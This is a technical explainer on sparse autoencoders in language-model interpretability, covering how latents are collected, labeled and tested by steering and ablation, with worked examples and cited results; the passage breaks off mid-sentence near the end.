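# Finding unplanted features with sparse autoencoders, and testing them with steering and null controls

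## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and why unplanted features need special proof

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts simple enough to understand. Each part is a unit that stays at zero on most text and switches on for some of it, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers don't specify these concepts beforehand. They give the SAE only lists of numbers copied from the language model, and afterwards they have to work out what its units respond to.

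Two papers brought the method to wide notice at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Several open model families now have ready-made SAEs, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a set for Alibaba's Qwen3. It is now easy to produce units, but much harder to establish that a given unit corresponds to anything the network computes with.

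### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every stage, the network's state at that token is a vector, a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the vector with which the token enters the network and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

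The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, so we can't expect to understand it by reading them one at a time. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network would behave identically. Neurons inside a layer do have a special status, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they are still often unreadable. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

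The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out on very small networks. Suppose a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space, and the activation moves further along that direction the more strongly the property is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Properties stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so when one is present, others appear to be faintly present too. This interference does little harm if most properties are rare, because they seldom occur together.

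Toy Models of Superposition describes an experiment in which a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two in the same plane, with some overlap. This shows that superposition can happen, but the paper called it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks. Templeton and colleagues, who built on the idea of superposition, still described it as not very well tested.

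A feature is a property that the network itself represents, while a latent is one unit of an SAE. Papers often use "feature" for both, which tends to assume without proof that a latent corresponds to a property the network represents.

### The equations

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, save the activation vector **x** at each token from one place in the network, and then train the SAE to take **x** in and give back something close to it. The encoder turns **x**, with *n* numbers, into *m* latent activations, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*:

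$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The function σ sets most entries of **z** to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few latents that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent *i* on this token, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

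$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total latent activation, and λ sets its weight. Some pressure toward sparsity is needed because *m* directions in fewer than *m* dimensions can rebuild the same vector in endless ways. However, training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions at unit length, and Templeton and colleagues include the length of each direction in the penalty.

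Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation vector is a sparse sum of the network's unknown "ground truth" directions, and they hope to learn a dictionary in which each of those directions has a near match. The loss has no term for this match. It includes **x**, but nothing about where **x** came from or what the network does with it next.

Two numbers describe an SAE's shape. The first is its dictionary size, *m*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use. The second number is L0, the count of latents active on a token, usually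 reported as an average. In the Claude dictionaries, L0 was under 300, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. He and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models they covered, with L0 targets of 80 and 160.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It pulls down activations that ought to be large along with those that ought to be zero, which is one reason why the main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

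- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and zeroes the others, so no token has more than *k* active.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, and typically goes with a penalty on L0 itself.

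### A decomposition by hand

A two-dimensional case is small enough to check on paper. Take the activation **x** = (6, 4) and a dictionary of three unit-length directions: $\mathbf{d}_1$ = (1, 0), $\mathbf{d}_2$ = (0, 1) and $\mathbf{d}_3$ = (0.6, 0.8). Ignore the biases. All of the following rebuild **x** with no error at all:

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Active latents (L0) | Total activation (L1) |
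|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 | 9.2 |

Row C is one of infinitely many mixtures of A and B. A limit of two active latents rules out C, but not A or B, which are equally exact and equally sparse. An L1 penalty favors B because B has the smaller L1 norm. If **x** was made by adding six units of $\mathbf{d}_1$ to four of $\mathbf{d}_2$, then B is wrong, but the penalty still always favors it.

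The example is somewhat unrepresentative, because three directions in a plane must overlap heavily. In a space of thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to right angles, and mathematicians have shown that sparse decompositions are unique if every small group of directions is close enough to orthogonal. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) write that it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries meet that condition. They also prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents for some inputs, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents will activate for a given input.

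A single SAE gives one answer for each **x**, so the ambiguity appears only when somebody trains a second one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for ten language models. In the middle layers of these models, a few very large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and have perpendicular components that cancel. TopK treats these options as equal, much as it does A and B.

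Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of each SAE by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart (a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the increase came from the change to the SAE's loss.

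### Planted and unplanted features

Experimenters can avoid the ambiguity by using planted features, which they put in themselves. The cleanest way to do this is to generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained SAEs on these activations and looked for the decoder direction closest to each true direction.

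When the planted features are known, we can count how many the autoencoder finds. Recall is the share of planted features that some latent matches, and precision is the share of latents that match a planted feature. Both can also be measured across tokens for a single latent. Recall is then how often the latent fires when the feature is present, and precision is how often the feature is present when the latent fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a standard benchmark of this kind, which scores how well the latents' directions match those of the planted features and how accurately the latents detect when each feature is active. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 planted features, some of which fire far more often than others.

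Both kinds of score are necessary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports latents that the encoder failed to select even though their decoder directions had a cosine of about 1.000 with their targets. Korznikov and colleagues found that most of the SAE designs they tried had good reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly.

An unplanted feature is one that nobody inserted or specified before the search. SAEs are attractive mainly because they promise to find features that people did not think to look for. But neither recall nor precision can be measured in such a search. Recall requires the total number of features in the network. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of that number for Claude 3 Sonnet, though they guessed that their millions of latents were orders of magnitude short. Precision requires checking each latent against a list of true features,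 and no such list exists. Nelson and colleagues state that without access to the true concepts, nobody can evaluate whether an SAE has recovered them.

They propose measuring stability instead, by checking whether independent training runs arrive at the same dictionary and activations. This is a sensible minimum, because two runs that disagree cannot both have found the one true decomposition. But runs can also agree on a wrong decomposition, as in the example with three directions, where every run with an L1 penalty would settle on B.

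A low loss does not prove that a sparse autoencoder has found real features. Templeton and colleagues describe their training objective as a proxy and say it is unclear how to balance reconstruction against sparsity, or how to tell whether the balance is right. Good results on planted features may not carry over to real networks, because artificial activations are built as sparse sums of fixed directions and it is uncertain whether a real network's activations have that form.

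### Three explanations for one latent

In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active, but only 0.13% of all tokens in their data. The network may have an Arabic-script feature that the SAE has found, but there are three possible explanations for a pattern like this. A test of an unplanted latent is useful only to the extent that it can distinguish between them.

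1. The network uses the feature. Later layers read this direction, and the output depends on it.
2. The latent reflects the text, and the network makes no use of it. Arabic text differs from other text in many ways, some of which leave traces in the activations, and a latent that captures a trace lowers the reconstruction error whether or not any later layer reads it.
3. The dictionary produced the latent. It exists because of the SAE's random start, its size or its sparsity rule, and another equally good SAE would have carved up the same activations differently.

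Most latents get their labels from someone reading the text on which they fire, but this cannot rule out that a latent only reflects the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls such labels correlational because they describe where a latent appears, not what would change in the network's computation if someone switched it on or off. Bricken and colleagues had the same worry and avoided more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because these might extract information from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

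To test whether the network uses the Arabic-script latent, the researchers set it to zero, and the network got worse at predicting Arabic script. The SAE's training did not use effects on the output, so this was independent evidence that the network relies on the latent's direction. They also trained a second network from a different random start, trained a separate SAE on it, and found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. This match makes it unlikely that the latent is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the latent merely reflects the text, because both networks learned from the same text.

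A latent can have a large causal effect on the output and still be an artifact of the SAE's dictionary. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the GPT-2 latents that failed to recur did the most damage when removed. In four models, including GPT-2, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. That fits their explanation that the latents' components outside this direction normally cancel, so removing one latent leaves the others unbalanced and gives the language model an error that the SAE introduced.

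## Collecting candidate features without a target

A researcher who wants to know how a network handles flattery can look through its SAE for a latent that matches flattery. In a blind search, the researcher instead goes through the dictionary without naming a concept or behavior beforehand and picks out latents that seem meaningful as candidates. None of these candidates has passed a causal test yet, but how they are collected determines which features the search can find.

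### Why search blind

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts than at acting on them. In the published results they reviewed, SAEs did badly when researchers specified the concept in advance. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents for Google's Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. SAEs did well when researchers used them to find concepts, such as those in news headlines that predict clicks, or those active inside a language model while it composes a rhyme.

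An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know that it predicts clicks.

The argument is plausible because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier with a known target should work better on the originals. Similarly, developers train language models to follow instructions, so the easiest way to get one to mention the Golden Gate Bridge is to ask. But prompts and classifiers both need a target, so neither gives us a list of concepts we hadn't thought of.

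Much of the evidence that SAEs are poor at acting on known concepts comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and several other methods that edit activations. The researchers used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it answered an instruction. A second language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

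Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even the difference in means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

However, AxBench took its concepts from existing lists of labels for SAE latents. If a label is wrong about what its latent does, steering with that latent will fail to produce the labeled concept, even if the latent captures a real feature.

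Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They matched latents from Gemma-2-9B SAEs to the tags that users put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, then steered with the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. For several forums, the results came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. On the concept score alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed.

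This is only a partial rebuttal, because we can learn little about a typical latent from the 50 best matches. The selected latents steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both groups kept their old automatic labels, so some of the gain came from picking better latents rather than from better labels. The selection also depended little on causal information, which is encouraging for a blind search. Jørgensen and Hansen had included a filter that estimates each latent's effect on the output, and removing it made only a modest difference.

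I think the distinction between known and unknown concepts applies when searching for features but not when testing them. Once a search finds a latent for expressions of regret, regret is a known concept, and the usual way to find out whether the network uses the latent is to steer with it.

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the concept without the latent. After an SAE has turned up surprise as a candidate, researchers can label which headlines contain surprise and check whether those got more clicks. The test doesn't use the latent's activations, so it works even if the latent is unreliable or an artifact of the dictionary. This works well for claims about headlines, but it can't settle a claim about the network. In the rhyming study, researchers found a "rabbit" latent active before the model had begun the line that ends in "rabbit", and they still ran interventions to confirm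 that the model was planning ahead.

A causal test has a lower standard than AxBench, which ranks ways of controlling a model. To pass, a candidate feature only has to do better than deliberately meaningless alternatives. The network could use a latent even if prompting always controlled the model better.

The distinction also has limits as an explanation. Peng and colleagues applied it to existing results, and they acknowledge that SAE results on known concepts are increasingly positive. The distinction is a good reason to search for features with SAEs, though it does little to justify trusting the features they find.

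### Five ways to collect candidates

The methods in this table differ in what they need and what they return, and researchers often combine them.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by firing rate | Each latent's activations on a large sample of text | Find the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and drop latents outside a chosen range | A shorter list, in no particular order |
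| Reading top-activating text | The same activations, with the text | Sort tokens by activation and pull out the passages around the highest | A page of passages for each latent |
| Automatic labeling | Passages with high and low activation | Have a language model name what the high passages share, then score that name on other passages | A short label and a score |
| Ranking by enrichment | Activations, and a record of where each concept occurs | Divide the concept's frequency where the latent fires by its frequency overall | A ranked list of latents, each with a concept |
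| Ranking by difference | Activations for two models, checkpoints or data sets | Subtract each latent's average in one from its average in the other | Latents ranked by how much they differ |

### Filtering by firing rate

Firing rate can help rule out latents, but it is nearly useless for ranking them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an attempt to rank latents this way in four SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of small open language models. Each SAE had 6,144 or 8,192 latents, with 32 active on a token, so the average latent in the smaller dictionaries fires on about 0.5% of tokens. Sorting by raw frequency put the always-on latents at the top, and every latent ranked "most interpretable" had "the" as its top token. This is expected, because a latent that fires everywhere fires most often on the most common word.

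As a filter, firing rate did its job. Keeping only the latents within a set range left between 20% and 61% of each dictionary.

The limits of that range are a matter of judgment. The lower limit excludes latents that almost never fire, which makes sense because they are hard to test, but it would also remove any features the network may have for rare and important situations before anyone had examined them.

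The upper limit on firing frequency is easier to defend. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined ready-made SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 and found latents that fire on more than 90% of all tokens. One fires on 96.67% of tokens but is labeled as relating to discussions of climate change. Another fires on 93.88%, and its label describes accountability and oversight in institutions. Someone searching by label alone would take both for specific political topics.

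### Reading and labeling the text

The passages that activate a latent most strongly are a natural place to look for its meaning, but they leave out its weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues warned that their latents might still mix several meanings at those lower levels.

The choice of text to run through the model also affects what a reader sees. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the data set used to interpret it.

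Llama's input begins with a special marker, and some latents respond to that marker far more strongly than to any word. Ronge and colleagues list a latent for "monetary values and financial information" that reaches its maximum of 156 only on the marker. Unless someone excludes the marker, sorting by activation for such a latent will return only the openings of texts.

There are also too many latents to read by hand. The Llama SAEs have 32,768 for each of 32 layers, about a million in all, so a language model has to write the labels. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the model compares texts with high and low activation and names what the high-activation texts have in common. A model then marks which texts in a further set contain that concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks agree with the latent's activations. Cunningham and colleagues used a variant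 in which the model predicts the activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

This score measures how well a label predicts activations on the sampled texts. A label that is too broad or too narrow can still score well if the sample has few texts that would reveal the error. One remedy is to write such texts on purpose. For AxBench's concept detection tests, Wu and colleagues looked for words related to each concept that have a second meaning, and had a language model write passages using that meaning. A latent that tracks the concept shouldn't activate on these passages.

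Another option is to take labels from people. This is what Jørgensen and Hansen did with the Stack Exchange tags. They measured the share of tokens in each post on which a latent fired, predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold, and scored the predictions with a calibrated F1:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here *TP* counts the posts with both the prediction and the tag, *FP* those with only the prediction, and *FN* those with only the tag. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a fixed reference share that makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. They set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is then about 10, so each false positive counts as much as about ten false negatives. This weighting favors latents that fire heavily on posts mainly about the topic over latents that fire on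 every passing mention.

This method can only give a latent a label that is already on the list. If the network has a feature that no forum user has tagged, the method will miss it or label it as a related topic. It therefore works well for checking a dictionary against known topics but poorly for finding unexpected features.

### Ranking by enrichment

Enrichment corrects for how common a concept is. Suppose a sample has *N* tokens, a concept occurs *n* times, the latent fires *F* times, and *k* of those firings coincide with the concept. Then

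$$E = \frac{P(\text{concept}\mid\text{latent fires})}{P(\text{concept})} = \frac{k/F}{n/N}$$

A latent that fires on every token has an enrichment of exactly 1 for every concept, so always-on latents drop out of the ranking. To keep the search blind, the computer can try every token in the vocabulary as the concept and keep the token with the highest enrichment. This limits the search to concepts that a single token can represent, so a latent for regret, for example, would show up only through particular words.

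Enrichment can also rank latents wrongly. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a concept, then *k* equals *n*, and the formula reduces to *N*/*F*, which doesn't depend on the number of occurrences. Suppose that in a sample of 100,000 tokens, one latent fires 10 times, including on all 3 occurrences of a rare surname, while another fires 500 times, including on all 400 occurrences of a more common word. The second is the better detector, because 80% of its firings are correct, against 30% for the first. But its enrichment is 200, while the first latent's is 10,000.

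*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes an example of this. The twelve "most selective" latents in the first ranking had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to measure the effect of an intervention. The fix was to require at least 60 occurrences of a concept before scoring it. Jørgensen and Hansen set a similar minimum of 50 posts for their tags.

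With the floor on occurrences in place, between 605 and 1,453 latents in each SAE had an enrichment above 4, and the study took the top 150 from each, 600 in total. For 191 of the 600, the concept was still too rare in the text set aside for testing, and 118 of those had the same concept, the token "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text used for scoring, well above the floor, but all 140 were in one article. A floor on the number of documents would have excluded it.

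Of the latents that could go on to a controlled ablation test, fewer than half passed, so even a careful ranking yields only candidates.

### Ranking by difference

Researchers who have no concept in mind can compare two things, such as a model before and after fine-tuning or two collections of text, and rank latents by how much their activity differs between the two. They have to choose what to compare, which the other methods don't require, but they don't have to guess what the difference will be. Peng and colleagues cite work that used SAE latents to tell the outputs of model versions apart. It found that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought to test for.

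Researchers can compare two models by their output texts or by their internal activations. If they apply one SAE to the outputs of both models, its latents mean the same thing for both, but the results describe the texts rather than the networks. If they compare activations, they can't simply subtract the latents of two separately trained SAEs, because latent 500 in one has no connection with latent 500 in the other. They need a shared SAE, which may fit one network better than the other, and some latents will then differ only because the SAE reconstructs one network badly.

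Confounds are the most common failure, because two sets of text that differ in the interesting respect will probably also differ in length, formatting or subject. The ranking doesn't show which of these differences gave a latent its high rank. Measuring the difference also brings back the earlier problems, since subtracting averages favors latents that fire often and strongly, while dividing one average by the other favors latents so rare that a few tokens can swing the ratio.

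A targeted search uses much the same procedure, except that the researchers know what they are looking for before they start. To find refusal latents in Qwen3, He et al. wrote a harmful request with a refusal as the reply and measured how often and how strongly each latent fired on the reply's tokens. Such measurements also need a comparison with ordinary replies, because a latent that is always on will fire on every token of a refusal too.

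### Labels that mislead

Most candidate features already have a label when they reach testing, but treating that label as a finding is risky. Ronge and colleagues show why. They tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written.

In basic tests, several latents behaved as their labels suggested. A layer 18 latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Latents for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also matched their labels.

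A different latent, in layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used other words, such as "casket". The latent therefore affects the output in a way that matches its activations, but its label is wrong. This may be because "coff" is nearly always the start of "coffee".

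The same thing happens in layer 18, so it can't be explained entirely by layer 29 being close to the output, where we might expect a network to represent the word piece it is about to write. A layer 18 latent with a label about Morocco fires on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras.

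Labels are also a poor guide to how latents differ from each other. More than 150 latents across Llama's 32 layers have "coffee" in their label. Three are labeled "references to coffee", but they fire on different words and have different effects when amplified. For the five coffee latents in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and checked which latent responded most to each list. The matching latent came first on only two of the five lists. The worst case was the latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", which fires on whatever follows "drank" or "cup of", including "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

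The researchers stress that they picked these examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate what share of labels is wrong. But the examples do show that good and bad labels can be indistinguishable until someone tests them on unusual text. In a blind search, it is sensible to record a candidate by its layer, number and decoder direction, and to treat its label as a hypothesis. If the label fails, the latent may still be worth testing under another description.

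Steering can expose a bad label, but the result may depend on the steering strength. Ronge and colleagues amplified the only tennis latent in layer 16 and had the model complete "My favorite sport is". The model answered baseball without steering, soccer at a strength of 1, and tennis only at a strength of 2. Steering with a latent labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" never produced a pigeon. When asked for an example of a bird, the model switched from a hummingbird to an American robin and stayed with the robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

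## Testing a candidate by steering and ablation

The direct way to test whether a network uses a candidate latent is to change the network's activations along the latent's decoder direction and measure the effect on the output. Steering pushes the activations further along that direction, and ablation removes the latent's contribution. The hard part is deciding how large the change should be and which part of the output to measure, because a bad choice can make a real feature seem to have no effect or a meaningless one seem to have a large effect.

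### Four ways to edit an activation

As before, **x** is the activation vector at one token, and latent *i* has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, here scaled to unit length. The common edits are these:

| Edit | New activation | Tokens that change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, with strength *s* | $\mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | All the tokens the researcher chooses |
| Clamping to a value *c* | $\mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | Those where the latent isn't already at *c* |
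| Zero-ablation | $\mathbf{x} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | Only those where the latent is active |
| Mean-ablation | $\mathbf{x} + (r_i - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where $r_i$ is the latent's average on reference text | Those where the latent differs from its average |

Both kinds of ablation are special cases of clamping. Adding is different because it ignores the latent's current value. If the activation is 6, adding 10 has the effect of raising it to 16, while clamping it to 10 raises it by only 4.

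Zero-ablation has no effect where the latent is inactive, so it needs text on which the latent fires. It therefore tests the latent under its normal conditions. Steering works on any text, and researchers often steer on neutral text where the latent is inactive, because a new topic is easy to notice there. Mean-ablation is useful for a latent that is active throughout a task. Setting such a latent to zero may produce activations that never occur in that task, and these unusual activations could themselves cause the damage.

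### The part of the activation that the SAE misses

All four formulas start from the original activation **x**. The SAE reconstructs **x** imperfectly, so **x** = **x̂** + **e**, where **x̂** is the reconstruction and **e** is the error. Changing the latent inside the SAE and passing the decoded result to the next layer would also remove **e**, so the output would reflect both changes.

The error can easily be larger than the edit. If an SAE explains 65% of the variance in the activations, the minimum for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the typical length of **e** is √0.35, or about 59%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. When a few hundred latents are active, a single one usually contributes much less than that. Some of the error seems to remain however wide the dictionary is. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding by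 Gao and colleagues (2024) that the error falls with dictionary width as a power law plus a constant.

The usual remedy is to keep **e** in place, as the formulas above do. Another is to leave it out of both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the network running on the full reconstruction with the network running on the reconstruction minus one latent, so the two runs differ only in that latent. But both measurements come from a network that the SAE has already altered, and a latent might matter more or less there than in the intact network.

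### Choosing the strength

The same steering strength can produce very different edits in different papers, because papers multiply it by different activation scales. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by a scale such as the latent's own maximum activation, so a strength of 1 adds about as much as the latent's largest contribution on ordinary text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) multiplies it by the activation of whichever latent is most active at the time.

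The scale also changes from layer to layer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with the same list of strengths at several layers. Their measure of activation size was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same strengths pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24. The model's text became incoherent there, and they excluded the layer from their main results.

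Steering has no visible effect if it is too weak and destroys the text if it is too strong. For example, Arad and colleagues steered a latent for hair in layer 22 of one of their Gemma models while the model continued "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance in black clothes. At a better strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated "hair" over and over.

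A test that only counted hair words would give the last output the highest score. To avoid this, Arad and colleagues discard steering strengths that produce more than three concept words per text on average, then pick the strength with the highest ratio of concept words to perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, as it usually does for incoherent text.

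Khan and colleagues filter individual outputs instead. They discard a text if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token repeats more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeds $e^5$ (about 148). At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the outputs. Such filtering is reasonable when testing whether a latent changes coherent text. But the discarded outputs are also evidence about the edit, so a result is hard to judge unless researchers report how many they discarded.

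Searching for the best steering strength gives a latent several chances to succeed. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths on ten instructions, using five to choose the strength and the other five to score it. Without that split, the latent's score would come from the luckiest of six attempts. Meaningless directions used for comparison need the same search.

Reporting the whole curve of effect against steering strength is usually more informative than reporting only its best point. An effect that starts within the latent's normal activation range and grows steadily is better evidence than one that appears only at strengths just below those that make the text incoherent.

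### What to measure

The most sensitive measure is the probability of a particular next token. It can change long before the generated text does, and measuring it doesn't require a judge. However, a blind search may not identify a token to watch. The logit lens can suggest candidates by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction would promote most if the later layers had no effect.

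If there is no expected token, researchers can measure how much the whole next-token distribution changes. Khan and colleagues add up the absolute changes in probability across all tokens and drop latents for which the total is below 0.01. This detects any kind of effect, but it can't distinguish a specific effect from general disruption.

Generated text is closer to what people usually want to know about, but someone has to score it. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and checked the counts on 160 outputs against an independent judge. The search was right about 97.9% of the refusals it flagged, but it found only 57.5% of all refusals because many replies declined in other words. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a steering strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20, where much of the text was repetitive. A scoring method that works on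 normal text can therefore fail on heavily steered text.

An edit with a specific effect should also leave the model's other behavior unchanged. One check is to run the edited model on ordinary text and see whether its predictions get worse. Another is to test related facts, as Hoang and colleagues do with the RAVEL benchmark, where an intervention has to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent. An edit that changed all three answers would show that the latents carry information about Paris, but not that they encode its country specifically.

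In a blind search, it matters that researchers choose the measure before they see the effect, because almost any edit will change something and it's easy to come up with an explanation afterwards. Even an unreliable label is useful because it gives researchers a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

### Input features and output features

It seems natural that amplifying a latent that fires on a word would make the model write that word. Arad and colleagues tested this idea by giving each latent two scores. Let *ℓ* be the top 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the latent, and let *T* be the set of tokens that activate it most strongly. The input score is the share of *T* that also appears in *ℓ*:

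$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the latent strongly amplified. In each run, *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token from *ℓ*, *r* is its rank, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

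For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the rise in that token's probability.

They scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way around. In between, both scores were low. Latents rarely scored high on both. The hair latent, for example, had an output score of 0.808 and an input score of 0.

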